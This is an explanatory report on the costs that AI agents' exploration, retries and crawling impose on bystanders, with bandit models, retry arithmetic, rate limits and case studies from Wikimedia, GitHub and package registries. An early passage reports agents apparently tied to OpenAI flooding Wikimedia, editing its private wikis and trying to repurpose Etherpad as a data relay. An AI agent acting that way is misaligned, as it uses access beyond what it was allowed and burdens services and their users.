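# Costs that AI agents' trial and error impose on uninvolved bystanders

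## What are these costs, and why does an agent not count them?

AI agents are software systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, such as booking a trip, repairing a program or driving a car. Much of their work is trial and error. An agent requests a web page to see whether it has the answer, repeats a failed call, or turns onto a street unlike any in its training. Each attempt has a cost, and part of it can fall on people who neither own nor use the agent. Economists call such costs externalities and have studied them for about a century, mostly in relation to smoke, fish stocks and traffic. They are harder to notice with software because a single attempt may cost a stranger a fraction of a cent.

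Sometimes the sum is large enough to notice. In May 2026 the Wikidata Query Service partly failed. Researchers, librarians and developers use it to search Wikidata, the free database of facts behind Wikipedia. Half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). In October the Wikimedia Foundation, the donor-funded nonprofit that runs both sites, reported that agents it believed OpenAI operated had sent its servers millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of queries to the query service.

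It is unclear how much those agents contributed to the outage. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation as saying that the traffic "may have contributed". TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* likened the traffic to a DDoS attack, a deliberate flood of requests, that "likely" disrupted the servers, which is a stronger claim than the Foundation's wording supports. Even on the cautious reading, the burden fell on people outside OpenAI. Donors funded the servers that answered the requests, and the Foundation's staff spent working hours finding out who had sent them.

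In this case, OpenAI was the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The Foundation was a *bystander*, meaning anyone who bears a cost of an agent's actions without being its principal, its user or a willing trading partner. If the agents did contribute to the outage, every librarian whose query timed out was also a bystander. *Exploration* means taking an action whose result is uncertain, partly or wholly to learn what it does. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that some of the agents tried and failed to turn Etherpad, a note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, into a relay for fetching data from other websites. An agent that tries such a detour without knowing whether it will work is exploring. A *retry* is a repeat of a failed action, with or without changes. An *external cost* is a cost that falls on someone other than the party who decides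 on the action.

That last definition can be too broad. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates an "externality of action" with an agent that orders supplies. The order affects the vendor's books, a rival's revenue, a manufacturer's cash and perhaps the safety of workers who use the product, and none of these parties agreed that the agent should have the power to order. But the vendor wanted the sale, and the vendor gained what the rival lost. A tally of waste should therefore leave out most lost sales, even though they matter to the people who lose them. They differ from the electricity a server uses to render a page that benefits nobody, which is a loss with no matching gain.

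Engineers leave bystanders out when they define the problem. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that computer science models two parties, the agent and the programmer or user who gives it an objective, while the law of agency has always had three: principal, agent and third party. Under that law, a third party can sue an agent who exceeds its authority and causes them a loss. Without such protections, principals could keep the gains from their agents and disown the harm, and people would stop dealing with agents at all. That threat works between people who do business with each other, but the owner of a public website has no deal with the crawler to withdraw from. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined, but those third parties rarely got notice of the act or a way to challenge it.

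### Exploration, retries and unfamiliar conditions

Trial and error affects bystanders in different ways, which call for different remedies. When an agent explores deliberately, it gathers information that is useful to someone. Comparing 200 shops has some value, but the agent could have compared 20. A retry usually isn't meant to gather information. The agent is repeating a request that failed, often while the service is struggling, and the remedy is mostly to wait before trying again.

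In learning by deployment, nobody chooses the particular trial. A company trains a system on some conditions and releases it, and the system then encounters others. For example, a driverless car stops in front of something it cannot interpret, and the people behind it wait. Its maker learns from the recording. The maker decided months earlier where to operate, in what weather and with how many cars, and that decision can still be examined.

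These costs can arise without malice, and traffic figures alone do not show whether malice was involved. *Perplexity Fends Off AI-Driven Attack With 48,000 Requests in 13 Minutes* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a hostile campaign that ran at about 62 requests a second, a rate that a clumsy program with an innocent purpose can match. In *Creepy crawlies* (2026), Konstantin Ryabitsev describes running git.kernel.org, which hosts the source code of Linux. Scrapers that he believes collect training data for AI models keep 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores permanently busy, but what usually takes the site down is a badly designed automated build system that copies the same repository from 20 machines at once. Unlike an attacker, the build system's owner is not trying to cause damage or steal anything, and may never hear of the damage. The distinction is not always clear, because the scrapers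 that Ryabitsev describes pose as ordinary browsers on home connections, which is hard to attribute to carelessness.

### How an agent scores its own trials

The simplest mathematical model of exploration is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine. A learner faces several options with unknown average payoffs. In each round it picks one and sees only that option's payoff, so it must trade off gathering information against earning money.

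Suppose option A pays $1 seven times in ten and option B pays $1 five times in ten. A *greedy* learner tries each once, then always takes the one with the better average so far. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the first try of A pays nothing and the first try of B pays $1. A's average then stays at zero while B's can never fall to zero, so the learner never tries A again. Over 1,000 rounds, it earns about $200 less than it would by always choosing A. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) states that the greedy rule can underestimate the best option after one try and abandon it for good, so its losses grow in proportion to time.

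*Epsilon-greedy* is the simplest repair. With a small probability ε the learner picks an option at random, and otherwise it picks the best so far. At ε = 0.1 it spends about one round in twenty on B to gather information, which costs roughly $10 over 1,000 rounds, plus some early mistakes while the averages are still misleading. The learner can do better by exploring less as it learns more. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves that if ε shrinks roughly as the cube root of 1/t, where t is the number of rounds so far, total losses grow no faster than about t^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. More sophisticated rules add a bonus to options that the learner has rarely tried, a principle called optimism under uncertainty. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that total losses under these rules grow at a rate of √(AT)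 for A options and T rounds, which is the best possible.

The losses in all these results have a name, *regret*:

Regret(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best option, and μ(aₜ) is the average payoff of the option the learner took in round t. Every term is a payoff to the learner, so if taking option a also imposes a cost e(a) on a stranger, the formula does not include that cost.

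Leaving out costs to bystanders can change which algorithm looks better. Suppose each use of A costs a stranger 30 cents and each use of B costs nobody anything. A learner that plays A in every round has zero regret, the perfect score, but over 1,000 rounds it costs strangers $300. Once those losses are subtracted, A yields 40 cents a round and B yields 50, so the learner with the perfect score produces $100 less in total than one that always plays B.

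Agents built on language models are scored in much the same way as the bandit, although the bandit does not describe how they work internally. Their designers typically reward success at the task, perhaps minus the money or computing time that the principal spends. A designer could also subtract the bystander's cost, as some training methods attempt, but somebody first has to know what that cost is, and the bystander is not there to report it.

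### When the principal gains and everyone together loses

Write V for the value that the principal expects from a trial, c for what the principal pays, E for the external cost, and S for the benefit that the resulting information brings to other people. A self-interested principal explores when

V ≥ c

while society as a whole gains only when

V + S ≥ c + E.

Suppose an agent checks the price of a kettle on 200 websites. The expected saving is $2.00 and running the agent costs $0.20, so its principal gains $1.80. But each site spends $0.02 on answering, or $4.00 in total, and nobody else benefits because the agent doesn't share what it finds. The principal and the sites together therefore lose $2.20. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why such losses persist. Each site loses just two cents, which is too little to justify a complaint or a lawsuit.

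The agent was right to search, but it checked too many sites. Suppose prices are spread evenly over a range of $4.04, so that 200 checks save an average of $2.00 compared with buying from a site at random. The first few checks produce most of the savings. A principal who pays a tenth of a cent per check would stop after 63 sites. If we also count the two cents that each check costs the site, the best number is 13, which still saves $1.73. Most of the harm from the 200 checks therefore comes from ones that were worth almost nothing even to the person who ordered them.

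Zeyu He (2025), in *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks*, gives a formal version of this gap. A decision-maker holds one option, is unsure how good it is, and can pay to inspect an alternative. Inspection has an option value, OV, with two parts: the alternative may turn out better, and the comparison also shows how good the present option is. People may therefore inspect things they fully expect to reject. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, too much exploration occurs whenever

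c ≤ δ·OV < c + δ(E − S).

With δ = 1 and the kettle's numbers, the interval runs from $0.20 up to $4.20, and the $2.00 search sits well inside it.

The model assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, independent and normally distributed values, an alternative that is worse on average, a sunk cost c, and an inspection that reveals everything. The inspected party bears E without compensation, and a utilitarian planner adds up gains and losses. The interval needs few of these assumptions, because it exists for anyone who weighs only their own gain against their own cost, whatever the shape of the distributions. The assumptions matter more for another of the paper's results, that lowering c can reduce total welfare when it draws in enough people who want only a benchmark. The paper's examples for this result are job interviews and dating, with no data on software, but an agent does lower c for its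 principal.

E also depends on the developer's precautions. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models the costs that automated use of accounts puts on platforms and third parties, including system load, as K(i) = ρ₀/(1 + ρ₁i), where i is the agent developer's investment, ρ₀ is the cost with no investment and ρ₁ is the effectiveness of the developer's precautions. The cost falls steeply at first and then levels off, so the first precautions do the most good. A price-checking agent, for example, might keep a copy of a page instead of requesting it again. The developer pays for these precautions but other people get much of the benefit, so the developer may invest too little. Most remedies try to make whoever takes a decision account for its effects on others, either through a charge on the action or a bargain between the parties.

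### When agents explore too little

S was zero in the kettle example. When S exceeds E, the bias reverses, and nobody makes trials with V between c + E − S and c, even though they would benefit society.

Research on *incentivized exploration* usually considers a navigation or recommendation service that can suggest an action but cannot compel it. The service is called the principal, and its self-interested user is called the agent. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) illustrates the problem with two actions whose payoffs are drawn once and then stay fixed. The first action's payoff is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, while the second pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The first user takes the first action because its expected payoff is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the second. If it turns out to pay exactly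 0.5 and everyone can see that, every later user takes it too.

Whoever tried the other action once would lose 0.1 on average. Each later user would then have a 40% chance of gaining 0.5, an expected gain of 0.2. One later user is enough to justify the trial, and with 100 later users, S is 20.

Payment is one way to get users to try an untried action. Another, which Kremer and colleagues introduced in 2014, relies on the service knowing more than its users. Suppose the service keeps the first result to itself and recommends the untried action whenever that result was below 0.8. Results below 0.8 average 0.4, so a user who hears the recommendation and knows only the rule has no reason to refuse it. But Chakarov and colleagues show that if half the users privately know the past results, and the first one was above 0.4, no recommendation of the untried action suits every user. More flexible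 messages can still work in this example, though not in all.

People also explore too little because they copy each other. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys a model in which each person has a private hint about which of two choices is right and sees what earlier people chose. After two people in a row have made the same choice, the third does best to follow them even if the private hint favors the other choice, and from then on nobody's choice adds any information. If each hint is right 70% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice in about one case in four, even though its members together hold enough hints to find the right one.

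Self-interested AI agents may explore too much or too little, depending on who gets to see the results. In the navigation example, every trial informs many later travellers, whereas the kettle agent discards its findings. The case for a large S also looks weak at git.kernel.org, where, as Ryabitsev describes it, scrapers repeatedly fetch the same 1.48 million changes to Linux from 922 near-identical copies, although anyone can download the whole history with one command. A driverless car is a better candidate for a large S, since a fleet that learns from one car's mistake may be safer for everybody on the road. Comparison shopping might be another, if it pushes prices down for people who never compare.

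The inequality V + S ≥ c + E adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a large S can make it hold even if the bystanders who bear E receive none of S.

### When one group bears the cost of another's data

In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) asked whether the mere presence of one group of users can make a learning system serve another group worse. They compared *minority regret*, the part of the total regret that falls on the smaller group, when the system serves everyone and when it serves the minority alone.

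Their main example is a route planner and two bridges with unknown travel times. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge, and the remaining 5%, one user in 400 overall, can take either. The planner uses LinUCB, a standard algorithm that applies optimism under uncertainty. When it serves everybody, it soon has plenty of data on the top bridge and little on the bottom one, so it routes the users who have a choice to the bottom bridge to learn more about it. When it serves only the minority, it has less data on the top bridge, so it routes the users who have a choice there instead.

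If the top bridge is faster, the minority's regret stays below a constant when the planner serves only the minority, but grows at least in proportion to √T when it serves all T users. If the bottom bridge is faster, these results are reversed, and the majority's presence helps the minority. The same travel times apply to everyone, so there is always a policy that is best for both groups, and the harm comes only from exploration.

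A better algorithm does not fix this. The two bridges differ by only 1/√T in expected reward, which is too little to tell the cases apart reliably after T journeys, so any algorithm must often send people the wrong way in at least one case. Raghavan and colleagues prove that when both cases are equally likely, every algorithm has minority regret of order √T. No algorithm can match the better of the two arrangements in every case, or even come within a factor that grows more slowly than √T.

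These results describe growth rates, and the amounts in the example are tiny. If a perfect journey is worth 1, each wrong turn loses 0.001. With a million users, about 2,500 have a choice of bridge, so even if the planner misdirected all of them, the total loss would be 2.5. The theorem shows that exploration can shift losses between groups and that a clever algorithm cannot always prevent this. The size of the shift on a real system has to be measured.

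The same paper treats exploration as a burden that future users impose on the present one, who would rather get the option that currently looks best. If users' situations vary enough at random, a greedy rule, which always picks that option, learns what it needs without deliberately exploring. The paper proves this for a greedy algorithm that updates in batches, with rewards linear in the features of each choice and small random noise in those features. Its regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible, and the harm from one group to the other essentially vanishes.

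However, both groups are users, and the planner is trying to get all of them across the river. Neither group's regret includes effects on the residents beside the bridge. Data diversity can remove the need for deliberate exploration, the trials an agent makes purely to learn. But it does not reduce the load from an agent that repeats a failed request or returns a thousand times to the website it already knows is best.

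## How do retries overload a service, and what do rate limits do about it?

Networks lose messages and servers restart, so repeating a failed request a moment later is usually sensible and often works. But answering a retry takes about as much work as answering the first request, and retries accumulate when a service is already having trouble. Much of the harm falls on the service's other users, whose requests take longer or fail.

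### How failure breeds load

Suppose each call fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the client (the program that makes the calls) makes up to three attempts. It always sends the first call, sends a second with probability p and a third with probability p², so on average it sends

1 + p + p²

calls per task. At p = 0.01, that is 1.01 calls, and the share of tasks that end in failure drops from one in a hundred to one in a million. At p = 0.9, it is 2.71 calls, and 73% of tasks fail anyway.

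The extra calls also raise p. Imagine a service that can answer 1,000 requests a second and turns away the rest at random, at no cost to itself. When 1,200 tasks arrive every second and nobody retries, one in six fails. When everybody makes up to three attempts, the load L has to satisfy

L = 1,200 × (1 + p + p²), with p = 1 − 1,000/L,

which gives about 2,220 requests a second, of which 55% fail. The service still completes only 1,000 tasks a second, and one task in six still fails. As a group, the clients have gained nothing by retrying. But a user whose program asks only once now fails 55% of the time instead of 17%, because other people's retries take up the capacity.

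Retries multiply across layers of software. An app may call a gateway, which calls a service, which calls a database. If each of the three callers makes up to three attempts and the database keeps failing, one original request from the app becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the database. This can happen when a different programmer sets the limit for each layer, because three attempts looks cautious for a single layer.

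Adding retries lowers the daily error rate but makes a small outage more likely to turn into a storm of retries (Marc's Blog, 2021). Engineers who watch the daily error rate can therefore miss the danger. GitHub (2025) reported that on August 12, 2025, connections kept failing between its search servers and its load balancers, the machines that spread requests across servers. Retries hid the fault at first, but queues of retries then overwhelmed the load balancers, and at the worst point up to 75% of searches failed.

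### Overloads that outlast their cause

In the example with 1,200 tasks, the overload ends as soon as demand falls below 1,000, because rejecting a request uses none of the service's capacity. Real services often do the work for a request but deliver the answer after the caller has given up, and this wasted work can keep an overload going by itself.

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for metastable failures, which persist after their original cause has gone. Such a failure needs a trigger, such as a spike in traffic, and a sustaining effect, which is a feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded.

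*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a worked example. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600. Replies slow down, clients stop waiting and retry, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but 1,400 requests a second are still arriving. The service keeps processing requests that clients have already given up on, so the clients keep retrying. To recover, engineers have to reduce the load below capacity, usually by blocking traffic, and then let traffic back in slowly.

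Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. According to the summary in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), retries were the most common factor that kept the failures going, present in more than half of them, and at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade were metastable. The study looked only at failures, so it doesn't measure how often retries help. Amazon employees write in *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025) that the usual protections, including retries, prevent or soften the vast majority of cloud failures, and that metastable failures are rare.

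The AWS outage of October 2025 is one of the best-documented examples of retries overloading a service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a database in its Northern Virginia region returned errors from 11:48 PM until 2:40 AM, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 PM. During those extra hours, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had to re-establish its claim on each of them. According to Resiliency Architect, an unofficial account, the system queued this work faster than it could finish it, so jobs timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers broke the loop by slowing the flow of new work. A backlog of network changes then caused further delays, so the loop explains only part of the nearly 12 extra hours. The retries came from AWS's own software, not an AI agent, but the disruption affected people who had never heard of the database.

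### Waiting, budgets and breakers

*Backoff* means waiting longer after each failed attempt. In the common exponential version with *jitter*, or added randomness, the client waits before retry n (counting from zero) for a random time between

0 and min(cap, base × 2ⁿ).

With a base of one second and a cap of 60, the longest possible waits before successive retries are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, and 60 from then on. The randomness matters because an outage makes thousands of clients fail at the same moment. If 10,000 of them wait exactly eight seconds, they all retry together, whereas random waits of up to eight seconds spread them out to about 1,250 a second. In June 2025, restarting tasks in a Google system all hit the same database at once because they lacked randomized exponential backoff, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata reproduces on its status page. Recovery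 in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Backoff spreads retries out but doesn't reduce their number. If the outage lasts and new users keep arriving, each of them still eventually makes three attempts. A *retry budget* limits the total. For example, a client may cap retries at a tenth of its first attempts, which holds the load it sends to 1.1 times normal however bad the failure gets. If three layers each do this, the worst case is 1.1³, or about 1.33 times normal, rather than 27 times.

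A *circuit breaker* stops a client from calling a service for a set period once failures pass a threshold. The client then sends a single test call and resumes only if it succeeds. A service can also use a circuit breaker to reduce its incoming load. On August 26, 2026, a burst of events overloaded a database behind GitHub Actions, the company's system for running automated jobs. GitHub (2026) reported that it had no automatic breaker for this, so engineers reduced the load by hand and at first let through slightly too much.

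### What a rate limit does

All of those client-side remedies depend on whoever wrote the client. A *rate limit* is the service's own protection, a cap on how many requests one client may make in a given time. Many services implement it as a *token bucket*. Each client has a bucket that holds at most b tokens and refills at r tokens a second. Every request uses up one token, and the service refuses requests while the bucket is empty. In any period of t seconds, a client can therefore get at most

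b + rt

requests through. With b = 100 and r = 10, it can send 100 at once but no more than 700 in a minute. The bucket thus tolerates short bursts, which are normal when a person opens a page, and stops sustained ones.

A refusal normally carries the HTTP status code 429, "Too Many Requests". The service can add a Retry-After header, which gives either the number of seconds to wait or the date and time after which to retry. If every client is given the same wait, they all retry together, so a careful client adds a random delay of its own.

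The client learns all this only after it has hit the limit. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller, 2026) proposes two headers that a server could attach to ordinary replies. One gives the quota, such as 100 requests a minute, and the other gives the current state of the limit, so that a client can slow down in time. The proposal is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Draft 11, published on May 23, 2026 and due to expire on November 24, was not yet a standard. In *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, Pardue judged the previous draft's design sound but the document "Not Ready", mainly because many small problems added up. The headers would only give clients information, so clients that ignore Retry-After today could ignore them too.

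### When the client is a language model

Backoff and budgets assume that a client repeats the same call. In an agent built on a language model, the model chooses an action, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result or an error message. The program may repeat a failed call on its own, and the model, after reading the error, may then try something different, such as other search terms, a guessed address, a mirror copy of the site, or a new script with no backoff. If the model tries five variants and the program attempts each one three times, one failed step produces 15 requests. If the agent splits its work among four copies of itself and each runs into the same fault, the total is 60. A budget that counts only identical calls would treat the five variants as separate new requests, so it needs to count everything that one task sends to one destination.

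An agent's ability to read error messages can also help. A fixed script will keep requesting a deleted file, while a model can understand that the file has moved or that the site's owner asks visitors to come back tomorrow. An agent could easily behave better than the badly designed build system at git.kernel.org, but whether it does depends on what its developers reward and what its principal asks for.

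Sharing a model creates a different problem. Say an outage sends 10,000 agents looking for an alternative source, and each has a one-in-ten chance of choosing a particular small mirror site. If they choose independently, the mirror gets 1,000 visitors, give or take about 30. But copies of one model that read the same error message may well choose alike. For N agents that each choose the mirror with probability q, and whose choices have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number of visitors is

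√(N × q(1 − q) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

At a correlation of ρ = 0.1, an invented but modest figure, the standard deviation of the number of visitors is about 950 instead of 30. A mirror whose owner had prepared for 1,100 visitors could easily face 2,000, even with none of them doing anything unusual. A program, rather than the model, should draw the random waiting times, because a model asked for a "random" number of seconds may pick the same one as its copies.

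### Code hosts and package registries

The load that software development puts on GitHub has grown fast. Developers pushed nearly 1 billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025 (GitHub, *Octoverse*, 2025). Fedorov (2026), in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, reported 2.9 billion in a single month, up from 1.4 billion in April. If GitHub counted the same way both times, that is about 35 times the monthly average for 2025. Merged pull requests, which are closer to finished work, grew much less, from an average of 43.2 million a month in 2025 to a peak of 90 million by April 2026. These totals include work by both people and agents, but GitHub (2026) named agentic development as the main driver in April, when explaining why it had to design for 30 times its scale at the time rather than 10.

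When GitHub goes down, the bystanders are developers who don't use agents and lose a working day. GitHub itself is hardly a bystander, since it sells its own coding agent, Copilot. On August 17, 2026, a new peak in traffic overloaded one of GitHub's data centers. A component failed to scale up because its scaling policy was based on the load on a different component. Four load balancers ran out of capacity, logins failed across many services, and automatic retries added to the load. Techzine's *GitHub outage escalates due to a bug in VS Code* gives error rates of around 20% for web and API traffic at the peak and about 50% for downloads of archives and raw files.

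Most services were back by 16:36 UTC, but the one that issues access tokens for Copilot took until 21:02. In a write-up quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026), GitHub blames an undiscovered bug in the code editor VS Code. When a token request failed, the editor could send many more and get stuck in a loop. Traffic to the token service rose from its normal 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Engineers couldn't fix every copy of the editor during the outage, so they blocked the requests at the load balancers and let them back in gradually.

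Although the service existed for an AI product, the retries came from ordinary code in a Microsoft editor, not from a model's output. Microsoft also owns GitHub, so even a company that bore part of the harm had missed the bug. Agents probably contributed to the traffic peak, which a bad scaling policy and the bug made much worse. Dividing the blame among such causes and clients is a separate measurement problem. According to Fedorov, GitHub has since begun to adopt retry budgets.

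Package registries have less money to absorb the growth. Registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript store the free components from which developers assemble software. On September 23, 2025, eight organizations that run or support registries published an open letter, which Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025) reproduces. They wrote that a few donors and sponsors pay most of the bills, while companies run automated builds and security scans that repeatedly download the same files instead of keeping copies. They added that generative and agentic AI was driving "a further explosion of machine-driven, often wasteful automated usage", but gave no figure. They asked large users to store copies of what they download and to help pay in proportion to their use.

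OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (May 2026) reports that the registries expected to serve over 10 trillion downloads in 2026, at a cost of millions of dollars a year. If the bill were $10 million, one download would cost a ten-thousandth of a cent, so no user has reason to notice a wasted one. New packages are more of a burden, because somebody may have to check them for malware. PyPI was gaining nearly 900 a day, about two and a half times its rate in 2025.

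In September 2026, the governing board of OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, supported paying for registries. OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) reports that downloads are growing 30 to 50% a year, mostly because of coding agents, while funding stays flat and teams of two or three people often run the service. The upward trend is clear enough, but the share due to agents is an estimate by people who know the systems, not a count. The totals are also imprecise. The Rust Foundation put 2025 downloads at close to 10 trillion, so "over 10 trillion" in 2026 could mean fast growth or hardly any.

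Figures are scarcer for other public APIs, the interfaces through which programs query a service. The failure of the Wikidata Query Service in May 2026 is one of the few cases with figures, but the agents' contribution to it remains uncertain.

### Where rate limits fall short

A rate limit caps each client's requests but not the total. If 10,000 agents each have a bucket that holds b = 100 tokens and refills at r = 10 per second, together they can send a million requests at once and 100,000 a second after that without any agent exceeding its limit. Tighter limits help only until more agents arrive, and they apply equally to a person who needs to send a short burst of requests.

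The service also has to tell its clients apart, and it can often identify anonymous visitors only by network address. Suppose it allows 60 requests an hour per address. A scraper that rents 100,000 home connections can then make 6 million requests an hour. The disguised scrapers at git.kernel.org exploit this weakness. The same limit allows 600 students whose university sends all their traffic through one address only one request each every ten hours. Limits per account are fairer, but they require everyone to register, which is a real loss for a public archive or a free database.

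Blocking traffic based on its behavior has a similar problem. During an incident in June 2026, GitHub (2026) recovered after blocking traffic that fit an unusual pattern. It then began considering changes to the routes for parts of its site that both signed-out people and automated workflows use, where a block meant for one group can also affect the other.

A service can instead cap its total load and reject the excess. This protects the servers, but if it rejects requests at random, the clients that send the most still get the most through. Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who worked on overload protection at Google, recommends rejecting the lowest-priority traffic first, never retrying a rejected request, and containing one customer's overload so that it affects nobody else. *GitHub Outage* (2026) quotes this advice in response to GitHub's explanation, which had focused on a lack of capacity. In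 the comments, a reader who manages hundreds of machines for running GitHub jobs objected that GitHub has no good way to decide which of its paying customers comes last. Another reader thought GitHub could easily put the people who don't pay last. That rule might work for GitHub, but nearly everyone uses package registries and public query services for free, including the agents that overload them.

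## What do AI crawlers and browsing agents cost the sites they visit?

Most of the web, like the package registries, is free for people and programs to use. A *crawler* is a program that finds and downloads web pages by following links. It starts with a list of addresses, downloads the first page, adds every new link on that page to the list, and moves on to the next address.

This is exploration, because a crawler cannot tell what a page is worth before downloading it. A link labelled "next" may lead to a rare manuscript or to the same 20 thumbnails in a different order. In multi-armed bandit terms, every address is an untried option, and each trial can add more options.

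Some sites have a practically endless list of pages to crawl. A library catalog with six search filters, each of which offers ten values or can stay empty, has 11⁶, or nearly 1.8 million, possible pages of search results, even if the library owns only a few thousand books. Kate Dohe, who directs digital programs at the University of Maryland Libraries, describes crawlers that spend hours following links to such pages. Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* quotes Jason Casden of UNC Libraries, whose site received about 15 searches for "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024. On December 4 alone, it received 11,329 from thousands of internet addresses.

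Crawlers also have to return to pages they already have, since pages change. If a page changes at random, on average λ times a day, and a crawler returns every T days, the share of visits that find nothing new is

e^(−λT).

If a page changes once a year, a crawler that visits daily finds it unchanged on 99.7% of visits, and one that visits monthly finds it unchanged on 92%. To avoid sending the same page again, a site can label each page with the date of its last change, and a crawler can ask for the page only if it has changed since that date. If it hasn't, the site sends a reply of a few hundred bytes instead of the page.

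### Rare pages cost more to serve

Large sites keep copies of recently requested pages in a *cache*, often in a data center near the reader. Sending out a copy takes little work. When there is no copy, the main servers have to look up the page or build it afresh. If a share h of requests finds a copy, the average cost of a request is

h × (cost of a copy) + (1 − h) × (cost of a fresh page).

Suppose a site does 1 unit of work to serve a saved copy of a page and 50 units to generate a fresh one. People mostly want the same few pages, so a saved copy might be available for 95% of their requests, for an average of 3.45 units per request. For a crawler working through the whole site, a copy might be available only 50% of the time, which raises the average to 25.5 units.

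The Wikimedia Foundation has published the best-known real figures. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, explain that engineers noticed during a migration how little of the traffic reaching the main data centers ran JavaScript, as a browser would. On closer inspection, bots accounted for at least 65% of this expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views. Per page view, then, a bot causes

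(65/35) ÷ (35/65) ≈ 3.4

times as much expensive traffic as a person.

That ratio could be too low or too high. Some bots run JavaScript, which is one reason to treat 65% as a minimum. But disguised bots also distort the page-view count. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, the Foundation later found that bots had made some of the visits it had first attributed to people. If bots made 45% of page views and the 65% stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 2.3. The figures also cover all bots, not just those that work for AI companies.

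Mueller and colleagues describe one occasion when this traffic affected readers. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, people opened his English Wikipedia article 2.8 million times in a day, and many also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate. Network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of the Foundation's connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. The Foundation can normally absorb such spikes, but it had less spare capacity because the bandwidth used by multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of scrapers. The Foundation did not estimate the cost of the scraper traffic in money.

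The type of request can matter more than the number. Wikimedia's sites get about 25 billion page views a month, according to Petrillo and Müller's 2025 presentation, *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. The agents that the Wikimedia Foundation linked to OpenAI in 2026 crawled millions of pages, but even ten million would be only 0.04% of one month's views. If those agents did help to bring down the Wikidata Query Service, their database queries are the likelier cause. They made fewer queries than page requests, but the service usually has to compute the answer to a new query from scratch.

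### Training, search and live questions

*FP-Agent* (2026) divides AI bots by purpose. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collect data to build models, and search crawlers build an index. Assistants make *user-triggered fetches*, requesting a page because a person has just asked them something. Browsing agents carry out whole tasks on a site.

The load from training crawls depends on how many companies build models and how often they refresh their data. User-triggered fetches grow with the number of questions people ask, and some replace a visit the person would have made. A browser often makes dozens of requests to show one page with its images and scripts, so an assistant that downloads only the text can put less load on a site than the reader it replaces.

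In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured such fetches between September and November 2026. They put test pages on two of their own websites, asked commercial AI services about them and logged every request. A question typically caused one request from OpenAI's or Anthropic's service and six from xAI's. All three services reused a stored copy to answer other users, which reduces the load further.

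The services differed more when the test page was faulty. When it returned a server error, Anthropic's service stopped after one request, while OpenAI's made three to eight and xAI's made five to seven. When the page kept redirecting to itself, xAI's service made 57 to 77 requests, Anthropic's made nine and OpenAI's made one. These tests gave each service the page's address, but an agent that has to find the right page first may open many pages.

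Researchers know much less about browsing agents. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes four months of unsolicited traffic to a research site, from January to May 2026. The visitors included search engines, AI crawlers and security scanners, but none clearly matched the browsing agents under study. But few people would have had a reason to send an agent there, so the result is weak evidence about traffic to shops or booking sites.

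### Who counts the bots

Nearly all web-wide figures come from companies that sell protection against bots. *terms.txt* (2026) cites Imperva, which put automated clients at 51% of web traffic in 2024 and above 53% in 2025. That total includes every kind of program, even ordinary API calls, so it does not show how much traffic comes from AI. It also covers only Imperva's customers, who may have bought its services because they had a problem with bots.

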